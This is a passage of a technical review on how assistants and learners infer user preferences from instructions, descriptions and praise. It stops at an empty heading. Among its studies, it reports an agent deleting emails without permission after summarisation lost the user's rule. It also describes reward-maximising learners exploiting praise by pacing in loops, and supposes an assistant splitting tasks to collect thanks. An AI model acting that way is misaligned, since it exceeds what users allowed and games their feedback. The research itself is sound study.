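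P(θ | u, M, H) ∝ exp(β′ U(u, θ, M, H)) × P(θ)

where β′ sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance, and the exponential needs rescaling so that the probabilities of all possible utterances add up to 1. If the listener doesn't know H, it can add up the results over several possible values. An instruction then suggests a short horizon, and the listener draws narrower conclusions about the weights from it.

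| Listener | Average reward in later patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

Picking at random earns 0 and perfect knowledge earns 1.75, so after one sentence the best listener earned a little over half of the maximum. Oddly, inferring the horizon H worked slightly better than knowing it. This is probably because people didn't follow the speaker model exactly, and a listener that is unsure of H can accommodate more of their departures from it.

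Reasoning about the speaker raised the reward from an instruction by 0.42 on average and lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. The loss probably occurs because the listener expects speakers to exaggerate. In the patch above, the false statement "spotted is +2" earns the tourist 0.99, against 0.77 for the true "+1", because the tourist follows the stronger claim more reliably. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's rewards will exaggerate, and a listener who expects this will hear "+1" and suspect "+2". But the participants almost always told the truth. Going by these figures, a listener that reasoned about instructions and took descriptions at face value would have scored about 0.97.

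Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) had predicted the exaggeration in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. They simulated speakers who maximise the listener's reward in the present context, and found that these speakers told the truth only about a third of the time. Their messages gave the listener a reward of 1.28 in that context but 0.52 across all contexts, slightly less than true messages chosen at random. The speakers became more truthful when they had to consider a wider set of contexts. In later experiments with people, reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that speakers make a graded trade-off between truth and usefulness, giving up some of each for the other.

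In a further simulation, the tourist made 25 choices and also learned from the mushrooms it picked. Without advice, it scored 12.1 points less than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom. The shortfall was 10.2 points when it took advice literally and 9.6 with the inferred-horizon listener. The literal listener did worse than the inferred-horizon listener partly because 57% of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom overall. "Take solid green mushrooms" may be good advice for one patch, but a literal listener makes the complete-command assumption and keeps taking them even after learning that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

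### How well people can describe their own preferences

The guides had a large advantage over ordinary users because they could look up the weights. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested people on their own preferences. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then described their taste for risk in writing for an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The agent used either the written description or the 13 choices to predict each participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

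It was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the description and 74% with the choices, so the description added only six percentage points. Two past choices helped as much as a description, provided the lotteries weren't too easy. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which probably favours past choices. A description should generalise better to different options, as it does with the mushrooms.

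People's descriptions could have conveyed more about their preferences. When Claude wrote a description from the same person's 13 choices, the agent's accuracy rose to 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy with the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. People also had little idea which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people chose the better one to act for them, which isn't significantly more than chance.

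### Turning free speech into weights

Menus also spare the listener from having to interpret ordinary language. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, players steered a robot towards coloured shapes, and their teachers typed whatever they liked instead of choosing from a menu. Sumers and colleagues reduce each message to a sentiment ζ, a number for how positive it is, and a list f of the features it is about.

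| Message | Kind | What f contains | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative feedback | Features of the objects the robot just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Command after the fact | Features of the objects in that corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Description | Blue square | +13 |

The method assumes that the sentiment equals the value of the target features plus some noise:

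ζ = f·θ + noise, where the noise has variance σ²

This is a linear regression, with sentiment as the outcome and the preference weights as the unknown coefficients. The learner's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each message changes it as follows:

k = Σf / (fᵀΣf + σ²)
new μ = μ + k(ζ − f·μ)
new Σ = Σ − k fᵀΣ

The bracket in the second line is the difference between the message's sentiment and the sentiment the learner predicted. The vector k divides that difference among the features, with the largest shares going to those whose estimates are most uncertain.

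Every weight starts with mean 0 and variance 25, and σ² is ½. After the message about light-blue squares, k for that feature is 25/25.5, or 0.98, so the estimate becomes 12.7. Suppose the robot next collects a blue square and a pink circle and receives the message "Keep it up excellent". The method scales f to add up to 1, so each object gets ½. The predicted value is ½ × 12.7 = 6.4, but the praise has a value of 17. Because the earlier description has already made the learner fairly sure about blue squares, their estimate rises only to 13.1, and nearly all the credit goes to the pink circle, whose estimate rises from 0 to 19.3.

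The learner also becomes very confident from little evidence. One chat message about blue squares cuts the variance of its weight for blue squares from 25 to 0.5. A teacher who praises a mediocre round to be encouraging will mislead it.

The researchers built three learners. The literal one applies the regression directly, using an off-the-shelf sentiment scorer, a classifier for the kind of message, and word lists that identify the features. The pragmatic one adds two rules of thumb. It treats a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as mildly positive, and after each message it lowers its estimates for the features the teacher didn't mention. The third is a small neural network trained on recorded games between people to predict the weights directly.

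In live games with 148 new human teachers, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the best possible score over ten rounds, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners, who could see their scores while the programs couldn't, had averaged 44.3%. The network had only 388 rounds of original training data and tended to misread negative descriptions, which were rare in that data.

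When the researchers replayed only the descriptions from the recorded games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6%. Reasoning about the speaker therefore helped with descriptions here, but it slightly hurt in the mushroom task. Both results can be right because the robot's rules of thumb fill in what people often leave out in chat, whereas the mushroom listener corrected for exaggeration that hardly ever occurred.

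A teacher can also describe what the agent just did, rather than what the teacher wants. This is the only feedback in ILIAD, a method that Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021) propose in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*. If the agent is asked to "go to the kitchen" but ends up in the bedroom, the teacher says "go to the bedroom", and the agent stores its route as a correct example of that request. It learns what words mean without any reward or demonstration, but it doesn't learn what the teacher prefers. With simulated teachers, it completed 31.9% of navigation requests in unseen tests, against 32.0% for imitation learning and 20.5% for the best reinforcement learning method. On a word-editing task, the figures were 89.0%, 93.0% and 0%. ILIAD needed five to nine times as many training rounds as imitation learning, and Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) prove in *Provable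 Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* that, in general, the difficulty of learning this way must grow with the number of possible responses. A model can now replace the teacher. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model relabel a robot arm's failed attempts with what they did achieve, and used these alongside the ordinary reward for success. Success on a real task rose from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, against 22% with the ordinary reward alone.

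### Sentences that do both jobs

Instructions for now and descriptions of lasting preferences differ in whether the sentence names an action or a value and in how long it applies, but either difference can occur without the other. Even in the mushroom model an instruction lasts, since the tourist obeys it in every later patch where the named kind grows. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives two chatbot examples: "Summarize this article in 200 words" applies once, while "Keep all future answers under 200 words" applies until further notice. Both are instructions, and neither gives the user's reason for wanting short answers, so an assistant that obeys the second cannot tell from it whether to keep its emails short too.

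A single sentence can also contain a task for now and a rule for later. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email Sarah, but to show the draft before sending anything from now on. Language-model systems often lose the rule when a conversation grows too long and they replace it with a summary. The summaries in the study kept only 17% of the lasting rules on average. In one test, the user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until instructed. Before the summary, the agent deleted no emails without permission in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. A separate program that picked out such rules and stored them apart from the summary preserved over 90% of them.

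The opposite mistake is to store a passing request as a lasting preference. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *MemBubble*, where they used language models to extract preferences from real chats. They discarded conversations that were mostly rewriting, translating or summarising, because these usually express temporary requirements, and had a second model reject any preference that went beyond what the user had said.

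Neither precaution helps when the same few words both give an instruction and describe a preference. The mushroom menus ruled such sentences out, since every instruction had to give both the pattern and the colour. A real guide would probably say "take the green one", which picks out a mushroom and also hints that green is the reason. Many requests in the flight-booking games that Lin and colleagues recorded were like this. "One stop that is short" identifies a flight on the current screen and partly reveals what the traveller cares about. A literal listener has to treat it as either an instruction or a description and loses information either way, so Lin and colleagues use a speaker model that mixes the two.

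## Inferring preferences from sentences that both instruct and describe

Lin and colleagues use a speaker model with one term for indicating a flight and another for describing tastes. They then apply Bayes' rule to infer the preference weights θ from a sentence, without first labeling it as an instruction or a preference description.

### The two parts of the speaker model

The model gives the probability that a user with weights θ, looking at a set of flights M, will say the sentence u:

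p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The first part, p_action, is the probability of the sentence if the user only wants the right flight booked now. The second, p_reward, is the probability of the sentence if the user is describing their tastes. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how "nearsighted" the speaker is.

In p_action, the user first settles on a flight x by the noisy-choice rule, p_opt(x | θ, M) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(x)), and then finds words for it. Adding up over the flights gives

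p_action(u | θ, M) = Σₓ p_refer(u | x, M) · p_opt(x | θ, M)

The reference term p_refer depends on a base listener, which is an ordinary instruction-following model. It reads a sentence and assigns a probability L(x | u, M) to each flight. The model assumes that users choose sentences the base listener would understand correctly:

p_refer(u | x, M) ∝ L(x | u, M)

with the results rescaled to add up to 1 over all the sentences the user might say. If the screen lists one JetBlue flight, "the JetBlue flight" is a good way to ask for it. If it lists two, the base listener divides its probability between them, and the sentence becomes a less likely way to ask for either.

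For p_reward, Lin and colleagues train a base speaker, a network that predicts sentences from the reward weights alone. This term doesn't depend on the context M, so a JetBlue fan is assumed to be equally likely to mention JetBlue whatever is on the screen.

With α = 1, the words matter only for which flight they pick out. "The JetBlue flight" and "the most expensive flight" then lead to the same conclusions about the user if they refer to the same flight. Earlier methods for learning rewards from language mostly worked this way, first identifying the action and then applying inverse reinforcement learning to it. With α = 0, every sentence counts as a description of lasting tastes, so a traveller who mentions an airline only to point at a flight appears to prefer that airline.

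### Working back from "the JetBlue flight"

Suppose an assistant tracks two features of a flight, whether the airline is JetBlue and how cheap the flight is on a scale from 0 to 1. The screen shows flights A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0, 0.5), so A is the only JetBlue flight and the most expensive. The user is equally likely to be any of four types and always refers to the flight they like best.

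A user who only wants flight A booked says "the JetBlue flight" half the time, and otherwise says something like "the most expensive one". Nobody uses the phrase to refer to B or C. So p_refer is 0.5 for A and 0 for the others. With α = 0.5, the numbers are:

| What the user likes | θ | Best flight | p_action | p_reward | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | (1, 0) | A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.650 |
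| JetBlue, and cheap flights a little | (1, 0.5) | A | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| Expensive flights | (0, −1) | A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Cheap flights | (0, 1) | B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.5. Since the four types started out equally likely, dividing each likelihood by 1.5 gives the posterior. The next table compares it with the posteriors from each part of the model on its own.

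| What the user likes | Action only (α = 1) | Description only (α = 0) | Combined (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| JetBlue, and cheap flights a little | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Expensive flights | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Cheap flights | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The action-only assistant rules out the bargain hunter, who would have asked for B, but it can't distinguish between the other three. The description-only assistant infers with near certainty that the user likes JetBlue. It assigns no more probability to a preference for expensive flights than to a preference for cheap ones, although only the former would lead anyone to choose A.

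These differences affect later bookings. If the next screen has no JetBlue flights, the choice depends on the average weight on cheapness. It is −0.17 for the action-only assistant, which would book an expensive flight, and +0.20 for the description-only assistant, which would book a cheap one. The combined assistant's average is +0.02, close to neutral on price. This seems right after one sentence that didn't mention price, and a booking from a different set of flights could settle whether the user prefers cheap ones.

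The combined posterior is halfway between the other two here because both parts of the model predict the sentence equally well on average. In general it is a weighted average:

P(θ | u, M) = w · P_action(θ | u, M) + (1 − w) · P_reward(θ | u)

where w is the probability, after hearing the sentence, that the user was speaking only to get a flight booked. A fixed α of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that every sentence counts half as an instruction. One player in the experiment typed "i like the flight that is $64". Hardly anyone's lasting tastes would lead them to say that, so an accurate speaker model would put w close to 1.

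### The flight-booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues built FlightPref, a dataset of people playing a booking game in pairs. One player, the customer, saw eight preference weights that were hidden from the other player, the assistant. Each weight was drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In the first of six rounds, the customer described the flight they wanted from a set of three. In each later round, the assistant could either guess the customer's favourite from a new set or ask for another sentence. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20. Guessing at random would lose about 58 points a round on average, so asking made sense until the assistant had some idea of the customer's tastes.

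The players produced 2,568 sentences over 813 games, about three per game. Some sentences only identify a flight, such as "jetblue one". Others describe most of the hidden weights, although even these rarely make clear how much of one feature the customer would give up for another. The rules probably encouraged long descriptions, because the instructions told customers to hope that the assistant would eventually book without their help, and both players earned more if it did. Someone booking a single trip has less reason to explain their preferences.

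The base listener and base speaker both use BERT, a small language model from 2018. Each turns the sentence into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for a flight or a set of weights. To calculate how likely a sentence is, the speaker compares it with a fixed collection of short sentences from the training data, which stand in for the other things the user could have said. All the models start with every set of weights equally likely and update these probabilities after each sentence.

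The evaluation used the 91 games in which the human players had scored highest. Held-out accuracy on new sets of flights came out as follows:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Description only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Combined (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Knows 2 of the 8 weights exactly, nothing about the rest | 51.5% |
| Knows 3 of the 8 weights exactly, nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

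The combined model is significantly more accurate than both alternatives, but most of its 6.3-point lead over the action-only model comes from treating sentences as descriptions. The evidence from the flights adds only 1.3 points. The scores might be lower with ordinary users, because the test games came from the pairs who communicated best.

Modelling the speaker mattered more than mixing the two kinds of evidence. Two variants that predicted the weights directly from a sentence, without modelling what else the user might have said, scored 53.6% and 52.7%. A speaker model probably helps because it can learn from omissions. A customer who feels strongly about both JetBlue and price would often mention price, so a sentence about JetBlue alone is evidence against strong feelings about price.

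### Why descriptions help early and flight choices help later

The combined model's lead over the action-only model was generally largest after one or two sentences and shrank as the game went on. Its lead over the description-only model generally grew, and was statistically significant after five or more sentences.

Six rounds of three-way choices can produce at most 729 different histories, but the eight weights have 390,625 possible settings. A sentence can narrow down the settings much faster than choices can. A customer who types "i would never fly with delta and american" reveals two weights at once. People also tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, which have the largest effect on their future choices.

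But customers then keep mentioning the same features. By the fourth round, another remark about Delta adds little, while a new set of flights presents a new trade-off. The chosen flight also gives information about features nobody mentioned. In one example from the test data, the customer talked about price and stops, and the flight they wanted arrived late. The action-only model correctly inferred that the customer liked late arrivals, while the description-only model learned about price and stops. Choices may have a larger advantage in tasks with more features and options, where people would struggle to describe all their trade-offs.

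### Deciding which job a sentence is doing

Lin and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a sentence instructs or describes. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may want a particular flight that happens to be the only cheap JetBlue one. The combined model hedges between these readings. To estimate how much a better decision would help, the researchers built an oracle that uses the true weights to pick the better of the two single-purpose models in each round. It reached 62.9%, 3.8 points above the combined model.

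That figure is an unreliable measure of the value of solving the problem. The two models make different random errors, so picking the better estimate in hindsight will improve on both models even if every sentence serves the same purpose. But the oracle has to choose one model or the other, and a good blend might beat it on sentences that both instruct and describe.

The oracle also doesn't measure what the user was trying to do. The action-only model had its largest advantage, 37 percentage points, on "the cheaper the better", which is worded as a preference description but mentions only one feature. The chosen flight probably revealed more about the other seven features than the words did. The description-only model had its largest advantage on a long message that covered airlines, stopovers and time before meetings. A sentence can describe a preference without its words being the best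 evidence of the user's preferences, so an assistant that sorted sentences by grammar would sometimes discard the more useful evidence.

The same problem arises when training the base speaker, because the dataset doesn't label which sentences are descriptions. The researchers assume that each training sentence is about either the flight or the weights, and estimate which during training. Sentences that the weights predict well then count for more in training the base speaker. This sorting uses the chosen flight and the true weights, neither of which is available to an assistant in use.

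#### Learning α instead of fixing it

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every user and sentence, but the inferred preferences depend on α. In the four-type example, the probability that the user likes expensive flights is 30% at α = 0.9 and 6% at α = 0.1.

For a single sentence, treating α as unknown and averaging uniformly over values from 0 to 1 gives the same posterior as setting α = 0.5, because the likelihood is linear in α. Treating α as unknown helps only if the assistant can learn a user's habits over several sentences, or if something in the situation predicts how the user is speaking.

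The mushroom model of Sumers and colleagues takes the second route. Its weight on the present patch is 1/H, where H is the horizon, and this weight corresponds to α. But the model adds a sentence's present and later usefulness before applying the exponential, so it favours sentences that are useful both now and later. Uncertainty about H therefore affects what the listener infers from a single sentence. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that assumed too long a horizon for a speaker who cared only about the present patch generalised too far, and did worse than one that took the words literally. Inferring the horizon and the rewards together avoided this loss. However, the listener had an easier task than a booking assistant, because every sentence came from a fixed list and was clearly either an instruction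 or a description.

A learner can also learn how an individual speaks. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) simulates a teacher who asks a robot to put two of three blocks together. One block is red and plain, one blue and plain, and one blue and striped. The teacher can mention only one feature of each, so "blue" is ambiguous. The learner guesses the goal and restates it in other words, and the teacher accepts or rejects the restatement. After each rejection, the learner lowers the probability of using those words for that goal by 0.1. With teachers who habitually named colours or textures, this learner performed almost as well as with a teacher who avoided all ambiguity, while a learner with fixed assumptions could not benefit from the habit.

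An assistant could estimate α for each customer similarly, by checking whether its guesses about lasting preferences turn out right. The block experiment shows only that the approach works with three goals and a simulated teacher who confirms or rejects every guess. Its learner also inferred the teacher's current goal rather than lasting preferences.

### What assistants save as a preference

Assistants with long-term memory face a version of this problem when they decide which remarks to save. Several recent systems use a rule instead of a probability model. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that saves a remark to the user's profile only if a separate model is at least 80% confident that the user is explicitly stating a lasting fact or asking the assistant to remember one. In a recorded session, a user planning a game night set a snack budget of "only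 sixty dollars tonight" and asked the assistant to keep forty as the usual limit. The assistant used sixty for that evening's snacks, saved forty, and still gave forty as the usual budget in a new session.

*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar rule in a system for buying cinema tickets. The system stores constraints and wishes that users state, marks each as hard ("must") or soft ("prefer"), and treats unclear cases as soft. It does not record a preference when a user merely selects an option. In an experiment with 33 people, final bookings left fewer hard preferences unmet than with a version that lacked the memory and the features built on it, but task completion rates and times did not differ significantly.

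Both rules protect against reading too much into a passing request. In the terms of Lin and colleagues' model, they also discard the evidence from p_action. A user could ask for the JetBlue flight on ten trips and the profile would still contain nothing about airlines. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which an optional process adds inferred preferences if consistent evidence supports them across sessions. This resembles using Bayes' rule to combine several weak observations that support the same conclusion, except that the system does not have to assign a probability to each one. Preferences that the user stated outrank inferred ones, and a current request outranks both.

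Memory systems still make mistakes about who expressed a preference and where it applies. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion and the user changed the subject by asking when their passport expired. LangMem, a memory tool, recorded the suggestion as the user's choice. In another case, the user accepted a suggestion but explicitly restricted where it applied, and agents that recognised the instruction still failed to respect the restriction. These examples don't show how common such errors are.

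Tan and colleagues measured a related effect by taking preferences from real chats and writing open-ended questions on the same topic but in a different situation. Each model answered every question ten times. When the model could read the whole conversation history, all ten answers were essentially the same for about 9.5% of the questions. When a memory system processed the history first, the figure rose to about 34%. The memory system probably picks out the preference but loses the circumstances in which the user expressed it, so the model applies it more widely. But users may want some of this narrowing, because the questions were on topics where they had a known preference.

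Training on users' comments can produce the same kind of overreach. *RLVF* (2024) tested 100 pieces of verbal feedback, each meant for only some situations, and found that existing methods also applied them elsewhere. Its own training method substantially reduced this, but models followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

### Preferences that experimenters hand out

The customers in FlightPref were acting out random weights, so they liked expensive flights far more often than real travellers do. This changes how ambiguous a sentence is. Suppose that in the four-type example only one traveller in twenty likes expensive flights and the other three types are equally common. The probability that a traveller who says "the JetBlue flight" likes expensive flights then falls from 18% to 3%. Lin and colleagues suggest learning a realistic prior from people's own preferences, which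 would resolve some of the ambiguity before the user speaks.

Like the mushroom guides, the players could see the weights on the screen. One wrote that price and number of stops were "a bad factor" for them, which nearly restates the signs of those weights.

Later studies have only partly moved away from assigned preferences. Lee and colleagues gave their participants requirements to meet, such as a child-friendly film for three people on Saturday at the nearest cinema. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) used conversations generated from artificial user profiles. Designers of newer artificial users try to make them talk more naturally. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) uses a check that rejects any user message that names a preference setting, such as "be more Proactive", and accepts everyday wording such as "don't ask me first, just book it". That wording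 is both an instruction about one booking and a hint about how much independence the user wants the assistant to have.

Tan and colleagues point out that artificial dialogues express preferences differently from real users, so they use real conversations. But the filters that make their dataset reliable also remove many of the requests that are hardest to interpret. Researchers also don't know the true θ behind a real conversation, so they can't score an assistant's guess against it. They currently have to choose between natural speech and a known right answer.

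Real preferences also change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of a million user actions. About 13% of them faded, and another 1% were short bursts that an assistant should usually treat as temporary. An assistant using a single fixed θ would count a burst of cruise planning as evidence about the user's permanent tastes.

### When the assistant misidentifies the flight

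All inferences from p_action depend on the base listener, which identified the right flight in only 74% of the test rounds. Suppose a customer wants flight A, but the listener gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.8. The action-only model then shifts the odds by a factor of about eight towards weights that favour B, and six rounds may be too few to correct the error. The combined model limits this error because its description term can keep the correct weights plausible.

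To see how much these errors mattered, Lin and colleagues skipped the update in every round where the listener was wrong. The combined model's lead over the description-only model after six sentences then grew to six percentage points. A real assistant couldn't do this, since it doesn't know when it has misunderstood. But a booking website could let customers click on the flight they want, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess which flight the sentence refers to. The customer's words would still provide evidence about why they want it.

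Language models have since offered a replacement for the trained listener. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied a human and a robot who cooperate in a maze to fetch one of four coloured gems. For each gem, a planner works out what the pair would do and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a blue door. A version of GPT-3 then gives the probability that someone with that plan would say "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The model needs only a few example sentences in its prompt and no training on the task. Multiplying this probability by the probability of the pair's later movements gives the posterior over gems:

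P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | plan for g) · P(a | plan for g)

Here g is the gem, u the sentence and a the movements. The formula multiplies the two kinds of evidence because the observer sees both, whereas Lin and colleagues' assistant receives one sentence whose interpretation is uncertain. Over 20 scenes, the model's guesses correlated at 0.96 with those of human observers, and instructions led to faster and more certain conclusions than movements alone. However, the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and the correlation measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a similar design, in which a language model scores the sentence against every command the speaker might have intended.

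In both systems, the goal affects the words only through the plan, which corresponds to α = 1. Neither would learn anything extra from a user saying "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the most expensive one".

Another approach uses the language model as the whole speaker model. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, so nobody has to choose eight features in advance, and adds goals when the conversation doesn't fit the existing ones. To update the list, the method has a language model play the user under each goal and uses the resulting probabilities in Bayes' rule, according to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which compares the method with its own combination of speech and actions. The role-played probability can cover both of a speaker's reasons for choosing a sentence.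 But it is a single number with no α, so a developer can't see whether the language model took "the JetBlue flight" as a way of pointing to a flight or as a sign of loyalty to the airline, or correct it for a user who usually means only one of these.

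## Learning from praise and punishment given alongside commands

A traveller who asked for "the JetBlue flight" can respond to the assistant's booking by saying "good choice", complaining, or saying nothing. This evaluative feedback takes little effort to give, and because it concerns something the assistant did, it can show whether the assistant understood the command. But its meaning depends on the habits of the person giving it, and untrained people don't give it the way standard reinforcement learning assumes.

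### How untrained people reward a learner

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people tried to teach a simulated kitchen robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down and use five objects. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, either for the situation in general or for one object. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. All but one participant succeeded.

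The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many participants used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions would earn praise at that point, so the reward could only be a hint to pick the object up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used. Q-learning cannot interpret such hints and credits the reward to Sophie's last action.

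Participants also gave more praise than punishment, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have punished less because Sophie didn't visibly react to punishment and so seemed to ignore it.

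These habits changed during training. Participants gave more rewards per action over time, apparently because they noticed their feedback was working. Many tried the object rewards early but stopped after correctly concluding that these had no special effect. A learner that expects the same action to earn the same reward throughout training will misread some of this feedback.

### Praise as a signal and praise as a prize

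An ordinary reinforcement learner treats praise as a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether human teachers give praise that such a learner could use. In their task, a dog starts at the bottom left of a yard of three by three tiles. It must go up twice and then right twice to reach the house, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

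Suppose the owner gives 1 for each correct step and −0.5 for each step back along the path, and the dog values a reward 10% less for every step it has to wait. When the dog stands next to the house, going in earns 1 and ends the game. Stepping back and then forward again, for ever, earns

−0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 1 − … = 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1

A dog that maximises reward will therefore pace up and down outside the house and never go in. The owner could stop this by raising the punishment for a backward step above 0.71, or by giving a reward of more than 2.1 for entering the house. Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a positive reward cycle.

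In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, and responded on a scale from a mild shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers also asked each person which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to nothing, so this count doesn't depend on turning scoldings and treats into numbers.

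The alternative is to treat praise as a signal. The learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind and asks which policy would best explain the feedback so far:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here fᵢ is the feedback that followed action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner treats praise for a forward step as evidence that going forward is correct, rather than as a reward to accumulate.

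Ho and colleagues then had 180 people each train a dog over ten simulated days. One of six algorithms controlled each dog. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated the feedback as a signal. By the end, people had taught all six to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as a signal consistently went into the house. The teachers didn't cut their praise when a dog exploited it. The dogs that planned ahead, and so exploited praise most efficiently, received slightly more of it than the other reward-maximisers. All six algorithms could learn the task, since a simulated teacher with well-chosen rewards could train them to do it. Two further experiments of the same size, one with dogs that never explored at random and one with learners drawn as children, had broadly similar results.

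People eventually give less praise. When a preprogrammed dog performed perfectly for seven days, the total reward around a six-step loop through the garden fell until it was indistinguishable from zero. This took a long time, and people never entirely stopped praising correct steps.

A learner that reads praise as a signal that the last step was the best move will still draw the wrong conclusion from some teachers. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, but another 16 tended to praise any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction. This second group may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route.

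Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expected a punishment that only communicates disapproval to work as well as one that leaves the punished person worse off. If users also mean their thanks and complaints as communication, an assistant that tries to collect as many thank-yous as possible has misunderstood them, and might learn to split one booking into several small favours to get thanked for each.

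### Silence as evidence

Teachers also differ in how often they respond at all. Robert Loftin and colleagues proposed a model of this in 2014, and MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014), in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, combined it with learning the meaning of commands. The teacher watches each action and judges whether it was right for the task, making a mistake with probability ε. After judging an action right, the teacher stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. After judging it wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. This gives the following probabilities:

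| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | (1 − ε)μ⁻ + εμ⁺ |

An explicit response is equally strong evidence from every teacher. With ε = 0.1, a reward favours "right" over "wrong" by 9 to 1, and a punishment does the opposite, whatever μ⁺ and μ⁻ are. The meaning of silence depends entirely on the teacher's habits:

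| Teacher | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability of silence if right | Probability of silence if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds equally often to both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.635 | 0.115 |
| Mostly rewards | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.115 | 0.635 |

Silence from the first teacher carries no information. Silence from the second favours "right" by 5.5 to 1, and silence from the third favours "wrong" by the same ratio. A learner that confuses the second and third teachers will misinterpret every silence. If it doesn't know the teacher's habits, it can ignore silence by setting μ⁺ equal to μ⁻, or it can estimate both values as it learns, using an algorithm from Loftin and colleagues.

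The model assumes that the teacher sees every action. A traveller who hasn't yet opened the confirmation email is also silent, and the assistant would need another way to recognise this. The model also doesn't account for rewards meant to guide future actions, like those for Sophie's empty bowl. It is a narrow case of a general approach that treats every kind of feedback, including corrections and comparisons, as a choice the user makes.

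### Teaching what a command means

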